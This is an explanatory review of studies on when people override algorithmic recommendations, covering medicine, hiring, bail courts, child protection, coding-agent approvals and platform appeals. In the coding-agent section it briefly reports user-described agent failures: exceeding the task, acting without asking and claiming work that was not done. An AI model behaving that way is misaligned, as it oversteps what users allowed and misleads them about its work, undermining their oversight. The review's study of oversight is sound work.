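Participants had been told that the AI was right 96% of the time, so deferring to it was often reasonable. By the odds rule, a doctor who is right 75% of the time should defer to such an AI. The participants' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. This doctor would expect to disagree with that AI in about 27% of cases, but would disagree in 75% of cases with an AI that is always wrong. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing each recommendation could have noticed the increase in disagreements. Yet only 8 of those 24 reported a decline in the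 AI's reliability when asked directly, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw its answer first.

A hospital could count those disagreements automatically. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can track a system across many patients. Doctors in the experiment had no patient to examine and no medical history to consult, so they could contribute only their skill at interpreting the same sounds. Doctors in a clinic may have more information but less time.

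Seeing outcomes may not be enough to correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classifications of patients and each patient's outcome with or without a treatment. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers, who had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, think the physicians probably assumed it was free of errors.

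### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI would make recruiters careless. Unlike the doctors, the recruiters were told how accurate their AI was. The 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. They earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test. This avoids the selective labels problem, because the right answer was known even for applicants a recruiter rejected.

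Recruiters either worked without AI or received recommendations from an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The first 12 applications were practice, and recruiters learned whether they were right on them. The results below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The result for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

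| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Difference from the AI alone (percentage points) | – | +0.4 | −10.6 | −15.2 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that people exert less effort with a better AI, and that a firm may therefore get better decisions from a worse one. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent much less time per application than those with the 75%-accurate AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters without AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI made people work longer. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application did not differ significantly.

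The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. The one-point advantage of the 75% AI over the 85% AI could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the 75% AI had a clearer advantage, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done better without the recruiters. They overrode it in about 26% of cases, and the drop in accuracy implies that only about 30% of those overrides were right. Dell'Acqua's model leads to a different conclusion because it assumes that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so their extra attention was less useful than the AI's recommendation.

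Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the percentages. Recruiters also reportedly followed the 75% AI only 53% of the time but reached 75.4% accuracy. To do that, they would have had to catch about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without it.

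The 85% AI gave recruiters little information that they could not find in the application. An AI that gathers new information may be more useful. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which recruiters could use information from interviews conducted by an AI. Candidates shortlisted with this information passed a final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from CVs alone. The final interviewers did not know how candidates had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. The AI interviews helped most with junior candidates, whose CVs contain the least information. Neither experiment tested a shortlist chosen by the AI alone, so they do not show what the recruiters' final say contributed.

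### Written reasons and the AI label

How a recommendation is presented can also change how professionals use it. In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026), evaluators screened early-stage innovations. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), those who saw an AI's recommendations without reasons made better decisions than those who worked without AI. When the same recommendations came with written justifications, evaluators followed them more often, but their decisions were no better than those made without AI.

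Because the recommendations were identical, the justifications could lower quality only by changing how evaluators used them. If evaluators gave up some overrides and their decisions got worse, more of those overrides must have been right than wrong, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. Similarly, in the hiring experiment in the previous section, visible reasoning reduced what people gained from a fact the AI lacked. The evidence here is weaker than it sounds, though. Only one of the two groups with AI clearly beat the evaluators without it, and that alone does not establish a reliable difference between the two groups.

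*Innovating with Generative AI* also warns that an AI trained on a panel's past decisions will inherit the panel's biases. When the AI agrees with an evaluator from the same panel, the agreement partly reflects those biases, but a written justification may make it seem like an independent opinion.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review identical recommended grades for the same student work, telling some that the grades came from an AI and others that they came from a person. According to Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, experts were more willing to raise a harsh grade when they thought it came from an AI, and the "equity gap" was 22% larger under the AI label.

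Parker defines that gap in two ways and gives no absolute size, so the percentage is hard to interpret, but the direction is still informative. McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes that people are reluctant to contradict a machine, but these experts seem to have been more reluctant to contradict a colleague. They may have corrected too much under the AI label or too little under the human one. If the harsh grades were mistaken, the AI label led to fairer results.

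### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large European savings bank. The experiment compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from the same AI when a human banker had the final say. The bankers' involvement did not make the advice worse.

In the formula from the first section, that result means either that the bankers changed very little or that their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. Neither would mean that they had added useful private information. Customers benefited because they were more likely to follow advice when a banker had been involved, especially on riskier investments, though they did not believe that the advice itself was better. Yang, Bauer and colleagues attribute the effect to the emotional appeal of human involvement. Giving a person the final say can therefore improve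 outcomes without improving decisions, provided that the advice is worth following.

### Why some professionals underuse AI and others overuse it

Part of the answer is that people adjust too little when the quality of the AI changes. The heart-sound participants overrode a good AI too often in the first block and a broken one too seldom in the last, and their trust in it hardly changed. A researcher who had tested only one of these blocks might have called them averse to algorithms or credulous, depending on the block. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, also reports both errors. Some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a mistake, even though the system was performing as expected.

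The form of the AI's output may matter too. Dratsch's radiologists and the heart-sound participants saw a category, which a person can only accept or reject. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability, so they could move a little towards it, and did. But these experiments also differed in the task, the AI's errors and what participants knew about its record, so they cannot show how much the format contributed.

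Practice seems to teach people more about their own evidence than about the AI's. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, compares the radiologists with people who checked facts with an AI's help. The fact-checkers mainly overestimated their own information and sometimes overrode the AI even when its confidence was 95%. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. Moehring attributes their accuracy about their own evidence to long experience with X-rays. About 60% of them had used AI radiology tools before, so some familiarity was not enough to make them give the AI's evidence proper weight.

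General experience does not reliably help professionals use AI recommendations well. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters gained more from the AI that was 75% accurate but less from the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to depart from any recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research in which experience did not reliably predict how much radiologists gained from AI. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

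The clearest gains came from new information, whether the person or the AI supplied it. The patient's history helped radiologists because the AI did not have it, and the AI's interviews helped recruiters because the CVs did not contain the answers. The heart-sound participants and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had much the same evidence as the AI, so their overrides could help only if they interpreted it better than the AI did. The recruiters working with the 85% AI did not interpret it better. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment did so once the AI's accuracy had fallen far enough, but by then they would have done better without the AI.

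## Records of overrides in courts, public services and companies

Researchers usually know the right answer to each case in an experiment, but records of real decisions rarely contain it. A court, for example, never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Because of this selective labels problem, researchers cannot simply count good and bad overrides.

### What a court's records leave out

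Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80 released, 12 miss a court date or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80 defendants, but only 70 of those the judge released. The judge released ten whom the algorithm would have jailed, and jailed ten whom it would have released.

In the records, 9 of the 70 got into trouble, as did 3 of the judge's own ten. There are no outcomes for the algorithm's ten, because they were in jail. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been between 9 in 80 (about 11%), if none of those ten had caused trouble, and 19 in 80 (about 24%), if all of them had. Based on these records, the algorithm could therefore be much better or much worse than the judge.

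The judge may have jailed the ten defendants for reasons that their risk scores don't reflect, such as a threat against a witness. If such reasons are usually good ones, assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the assumption leaves out the private information that the right to override is supposed to bring in.

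Researchers can learn more when chance decides which judge hears a case, whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice, or whether the advice is correct.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Their working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, relied on the chance assignment of judges to cases. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for new crime, and release for everyone else.

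The judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. The second group was much larger, so the two kinds of override nearly cancelled out in number. They changed which defendants were released but had little effect on the overall release rate, which was 83% under the judges and would have been about 84% under the algorithm.

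Individual judges varied more, with release rates from just above 70% to over 95%. A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate simply because they release only the safest defendants, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate the court would have had if it had released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only out of a general preference for strictness or leniency will match this benchmark, while one who is better than the algorithm at judging which defendants are riskier will have a lower misconduct rate.

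The benchmark includes outcomes for people who stayed in jail, which the researchers had to estimate by comparing judges. Judges in the city work rotating shifts, so those on comparable shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release from that group is close to the rate the whole group would have had. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate, fitted a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs. For all defendants together, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released is 14.7%.

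About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the defendants they released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 69% of the judges did worse than random selection would have. Defendants chosen at random would have had a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% for those the judges chose to release. Taken literally, these figures imply that releasing every defendant would have led to a lower misconduct rate among those released.

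That last finding is the least certain. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0 point, so it is little more than one standard error from 15.9%. The share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so it could be anywhere from about four judges in ten to nearly all of them. The comparison with the algorithm is much more certain. Even when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, they found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share was 91%. Without the chance assignment of judges, best-case and worst-case assumptions would have put the share anywhere between 0% and 98%.

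### What the better judges seemed to use

The remaining 10% amounts to about six judges. The standard error on that share is 6 percentage points, so the true number could be close to zero or as high as 14 judges. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. That is good evidence that some judges are consistently better than others, but it doesn't establish that any of them beat the algorithm.

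To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. They called a judge high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, since a judge who was 80% likely to do worse would still count as high-skill. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The overall average was 2.4 points above the algorithm's, so the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases. Using the same estimates to sort the judges and to compare the groups also tends to exaggerate the gap.

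High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the algorithm's data. So the researchers built a model of each group that predicted its release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, leaving out the judges' private information. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their group and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so whatever the judges added from outside the algorithm's data improved the high-skill group's decisions and worsened the low-skill group's.

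Most of this information was on paper. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, from a report that includes the risk scores and details the algorithm doesn't use, such as the exact charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The hearing is by video and usually lasts under five minutes, and the judge rarely asks anything, so the better judges can't have gained much from watching a defendant's face.

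The low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer, although both facts predict misconduct. They also reacted more strongly when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable reduction in misconduct, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

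In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges gave more weight than the low-skill judges to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, and less to race. When releasing defendants, the high-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, but 9.9 points less likely to demand money.

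These conditions, such as supervision or treatment, might themselves keep a defendant out of trouble. A judge who orders them for the right people would then have a low misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release. Private information would still matter, because the judge has to know who has a drug problem, but the gain would come from the conditions. Angelova and colleagues treat every decision as either release or detention, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations. They call their evidence on how judges use information suggestive.

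They also propose giving the algorithm the information that the better judges use. This looks feasible because much of that information is already in a written report, and it would leave the judges with less to add.

### A randomized trial of the advice

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced in the first section, instead randomized whether court commissioners saw the advice. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners could see the risk assessment in half of first hearings and had no duty to follow it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. When commissioners did not see the tool's recommendation, their decisions differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced such disagreements by only 5.6 percentage points, so the advice could not have improved many decisions, however good it was.

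The researchers could only put bounds on the difference between the tool and the judge, but such bounds can be informative because only disagreements affect the difference. Suppose the judge and the tool disagree about 30 defendants out of 100. In 24 of these cases, the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the defendant without it, so the outcome is visible. If 6 of the 24 commit a crime, the tool was right about 6 and wrong about 18, which gives it 12 more errors than the judge. In the other 6 cases, the judge imposed cash bail against the tool's advice, and nobody knows which was right. Those cases can change the difference by at most 6 in either direction, so the tool must make between 6 and 18 more errors than the judge.

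The real tool was also harsher than the judge in most disagreements, which is why so much of the evidence could be observed. Randomization narrows the range further because the defendants in the two halves of the trial are alike, so an outcome hidden in one half may be observed among similar people in the other.

The tool's extra errors were mainly unnecessary cash bail, so whether it does worse than the judge overall depends on how heavily those errors are weighted. For new crimes, the results clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new offence. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs.

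Ben-Michael and colleagues then worked out when the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found shows it only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning of possible violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases.

The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic city studies tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, which also tests where its designers set the cutoff.

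An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cutoff is badly set. Suppose 25 defendants in 100 would commit a crime, and a tool ranks all 100 perfectly but recommends cash bail for the 40 riskiest. It makes 15 errors. A judge who imposes cash bail on 20 people, 16 of whom would have offended, makes 13 errors, because 4 people get cash bail who would not have offended and 9 who would have offended do not get it. The tool would have made only 5 errors if it had also recommended cash bail for 20 people. In Wisconsin, overrides may have helped mainly by correcting a cutoff that was too strict. A county could make that correction once, for everybody, by moving the cutoff.

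Ben-Michael and colleagues present the Wisconsin figures, which come from interim data, as an illustration of their method. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which re-examines the trial, adds that an experiment's design can affect how judges respond to a score. For example, a judge who sees a score in every second case may treat it differently from one who sees it every day.

### When the score itself was wrong

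Overrides had better results in a study of the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the service in Xu's example. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a computer fault that would have been unethical to create as an experiment.

Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. When the records suggest an especially high chance that a child will end up in care, the tool marks the report as a mandatory investigation, though a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval. During the first months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

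The tool influenced the workers' decisions. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share they investigated among reports that belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58% to 71%. They followed the displayed score less often when it was mistaken, investigating 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked that way.

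The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. When a social worker then visited the family, more than half of the underestimated cases led to services, compared with 15% of the rest. This outcome is also subject to selective labels, because only the families the workers chose to investigate received a visit. The workers corrected less for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

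These workers did what most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment failed to do, most likely because they could open the records that the tool had misread and had heard the call themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might rely on it more. The tool gave no explanation. A list of its inputs might have revealed the zeros, but it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the file.

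The study shows that people can catch a malfunction, which is a more modest achievement than improving on a tool that works. It counts a score as wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, whatever the actual danger to the child. Much of the workers' extra information was the correct version of the tool's own data, so repairing the database would have removed that advantage. Some recalculated scores also reflect details that changed after the call, such as which adult was under suspicion, though the researchers expect this to matter less than the zeros.

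Call workers may help even when the tool is working. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of the same hotline by Cheng and colleagues. In that analysis, the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. The narrower gap means more equal treatment, but it does not by itself show whether the workers picked the right families.

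### Scores that hardly mattered

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. They trained two models that predicted the university's admissions decisions about equally well, and expressed each prediction as a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

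Among applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. This fairly describes the average, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of 1 percentage point, which is also consistent with the data, would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

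University admissions have no agreed correct answer, so Lee and colleagues measured only whether the score influenced officers' decisions, not whether the officers or the score were right. This avoids the selective labels problem, but the experiment can't distinguish officers who ignored the score because they had read the essays carefully from officers who never looked at it.

### Managers and merchants

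Companies can often see more of the outcome. A firm learns how the people it hires turn out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied firms that tested job applicants and let managers hire against the test's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues report that, in this study, managers who overruled the test more often than others did ended up with worse hires.

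If managers overruled the test mostly because they had noticed something valuable in an applicant, those who overruled it more often should have hired at least as well as the others. The finding therefore suggests that many exceptions came from misplaced confidence or personal taste. But it compares managers, not individual decisions. A manager who overrules the test 30 times may be right 10 times, and a firm that banned exceptions would lose those 10 good decisions. Managers may also care about qualities that the firm's measure of a good hire leaves out.

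In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of letting merchants override a system that recommends what to stock. The overrides lowered profits on average but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. This fits the theory well, because a new product has little sales history for the system to learn from, while a merchant may have heard from customers or suppliers that demand is about to rise. For an established product, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to count the same evidence twice.

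The Zhejiang lender's records show the same mixture of gains and losses. In both companies, the average result doesn't show which cases people should be free to change, which matters more to a manager. The retailer could use the age of the product, which it already knew, to decide. Bail courts have no such simple marker. Angelova and colleagues found that a history in law enforcement was associated with worse decisions, but none of the other characteristics they checked, including experience, political affiliation and a law degree, distinguished the better judges.

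### Approving the actions of coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, generate a new kind of override record. Many prompt the user for permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file or running a command. The user can approve or refuse, interrupt the agent while it works, or undo its changes later. A developer can count all of these responses, but a high approval rate does not show that the agent is reliable or that people are supervising it.

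Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do damage. A careful user refuses 18 of the harmful actions and, out of caution, 10 harmless ones. A second user refuses 28 at random without reading the requests. Both users have an approval rate of 97.2%, but the second will on average stop fewer than one of the harmful actions. To tell the two users apart, a developer would have to know which actions were harmful, for instance by planting a few in a test.

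The log of refusals is also a biased sample of what goes wrong, because users can refuse only what they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected more than 160,000 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the failures that users described into 23 categories, such as going beyond the task, taking important steps without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The ones that these users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If those ratings are accurate, the worst failures are the most likely to be logged as approvals.

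Users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it easier to notice than users who only considered it plausible. Perhaps people learn what to look for after something has gone wrong once. Or people may remember the failures that are easy to notice, while users who missed a failure would report never having had it. Mittal and colleagues measured users' opinions, not how often they caught failures, so the study can't separate these explanations.

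Interruptions are also ambiguous, because a user may stop an agent either to correct a mistake or to add something they forgot to mention. An experienced user might approve every action in advance and then watch the agent closely, ready to step in. Approval records alone would make that user look inattentive. Undoing an action is stronger evidence of an error, but it may happen weeks later, and a colleague may do it without the correction appearing in the agent's log.

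### What an override rate can and cannot tell

In the formula from the first section, the effect of overrides on accuracy depends on both the override rate, *r*, and the share of overrides that correct an error, *q*. No general rule connects *r* to the effect on accuracy. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges whose private information helped had about the same *r* as judges whose private information hurt. Among Hoffman, Kahn and Li's hiring managers, a higher *r* went with worse results.

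Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. The drop in overrides did not reflect growing trust in the algorithm, and misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra compliance did little to make the public safer.

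The wording of the advice also matters. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. It finds that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright interprets this as a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions, which is what McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts when a recommendation lets people shift blame. A court could therefore raise or lower its override rate by changing how it presents the advice, even if nobody learns anything new about a defendant.

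Some overrides serve goals other than accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have agreed that these defendants were likely to reoffend but still thought that their youth called for a shorter sentence. Counting such decisions as prediction errors would misread a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence. The direction of overrides can also reveal problems that the overall rate does not show. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

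The override rate limits how much overrides can change accuracy. If people change 18% of decisions, as the mid-Atlantic judges did, overrides can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 18 percentage points. A rate near zero means that the right to override has almost no effect, possibly because the system is nearly always right.

Comparing override rates can reveal more than any single rate. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned similar defendants, and one overrides 10% of the algorithm's recommendations while the other overrides 30%. Then at least 20 in every 100 defendants would have had a different decision from the other judge. If each case has a right answer, one of the judges must be wrong about each of those defendants, though the rates don't show which one. A sudden rise in one office's rate may mean that the system has broken, as in Allegheny County, that the cases have changed,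 or that an election has ended. Someone has to read the case files to find out.

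## Appeals, later reversals and the effect of expecting to be overruled

When people can appeal against decisions, they choose which cases get reviewed. A reviewer who can only reverse decisions sees the few that somebody has disputed, and those are already in force. An officer with a veto can stop any decision before it takes effect, but has to look at all of them to use the power well.

One advantage of the delay is that new evidence can arrive. An applicant who has been refused knows what to dispute and may have the document that the system lacked, so the private information often comes from the appellant rather than the reviewer. But the original decision may do harm before the appeal is decided. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), users whose accounts Facebook closes lose access to all its services while their appeal is pending. Across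 Facebook and Instagram, Meta decides half of all complaints from users about their own posts and accounts in less than an hour, but appeals against a lost benefit or a fraud penalty can take far longer.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If 10% of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, and 1% of the others do, reviewers receive 10 appeals against errors and 9 against correct decisions. If they judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 10 of the 19 decisions, a reversal rate of about 53%, although the system's error rate was 10%. The other 90 errors stand, so appeals raise accuracy only from 90% to 91%.

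Write *a* for the AI-alone benchmark, as before, and *k* for how many times likelier a wrongly treated person is to appeal than anybody else. With perfect reviewers, the odds that an appeal succeeds are

*k*(1 − *a*) / *a*.

In the example, *k* is 10 and the odds are 10 to 9. A system that errs in only 1% of cases would have the same reversal rate if *k* were 110. The rate can also fall while the appeals process improves. If appealing became so easy that half of the wrongly treated people and a fifth of the others appealed, the reversal rate would drop to 22% (50 of 230 appeals), although reviewers would correct five times as many errors.

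Selection also changes how much evidence a reviewer needs. Under the odds rule from the first section, someone who overrides this system on a hunch that is right 70% of the time will be correct in only 21% of cases. Among the 19 appeals, however, the system is wrong slightly more often than it is right, so reversing a decision on the same hunch would be correct 72% of the time. An appeal, like the robot's request in Tong's model, is informative because it is much more likely when something has gone wrong. If appealing became as easy as in the second example, reversing on that hunch would be correct only 39% of the time, and the reviewer would need better evidence.

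This partly answers the objection in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The essay traces this finding to a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Sele and Chugunova's experiment found the same, but its participants adjusted cases that had not been selected by appeal, using facts the model already had. Appeals can do better if wrongly treated people are much more likely to appeal or if the appeals bring new facts, but otherwise the objection holds.

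### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts, and the resulting reports include how often platforms reverse those decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 and calls it the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate".

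Facebook's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 show how misleading that description can be. The percentages below come from the counts in Meta's report.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that succeeded | Removals reversed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
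| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook reversed the same share of its removals for cybersecurity and for hateful conduct, although complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded about eight times as often. People whose posts it removed for hateful conduct complained much more often and usually lost, so the success rate of complaints is not a good measure of how often Facebook made mistakes. The last column is not an error rate either, because it leaves out errors that nobody complained about. It is also approximate, since some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

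Meta's own indicator is the share of automated removals and other automated actions that it later undid, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta concedes that some of the actions it undid were not errors and that it does not undo every error. For Facebook posts, the share was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. This may be because Meta's systems are worse at Italian or because Italian speakers complain more.

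TikTok told regulators that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 had proved correct, Social Media Today reports, but Maynard finds that the company reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users disputed. Both figures can be true if wrongly treated users were about 35 times as likely to complain as the rest. But if "correct" only means that nobody overturned the decision, the 97.6% includes every error that nobody appealed.

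YouTube reversed 9.6% of disputed decisions. By Maynard's count, it also suspended about 1.5 million users for making plainly unfounded complaints, so many weak complaints could explain the low reversal rate. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, and the threat of suspension may deter people with valid ones.

A decision can be reversed without anyone judging whether it was right. YouTube's Content ID system matches uploaded videos against copyright owners' material and makes claims on their behalf. It made most of the more than 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won over 65% of those disputes, typically because the claimant dropped the claim or missed the deadline.

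Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. According to Maynard, they did so in 85.5% of the cases they decided in the second half. But they decided only 7,770 cases in those six months, while the platforms decided 45.3 million complaints. We can infer little about the platforms' other decisions from such a small and unusual sample.

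### Errors that nobody appealed

Errors like the 90 left uncorrected in the earlier example usually stay hidden. Michigan found such errors because it reviewed decisions that people had not disputed.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review of some of these cases found the system had been wrong 93% of the time. The state then reviewed cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 such cases it had reviewed by May 2017. The rate may be lower because staff caught some of the computer's mistakes, or because they handled different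 kinds of cases.

The agency reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties against people who had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The lack of an appeal was therefore poor evidence that a penalty was correct. Refunds totaled $20.8 million, and many recipients had waited two years or more.

People may fail to appeal because they don't know they can, or because it takes too much time or money. But even well-informed people let errors stand when a failed appeal carries a penalty. Since 2026, Major League Baseball has let players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the umpire was right. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges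 in 1,974 games. The system overturned 53.6% of those calls, but players left many other wrong calls unchallenged.

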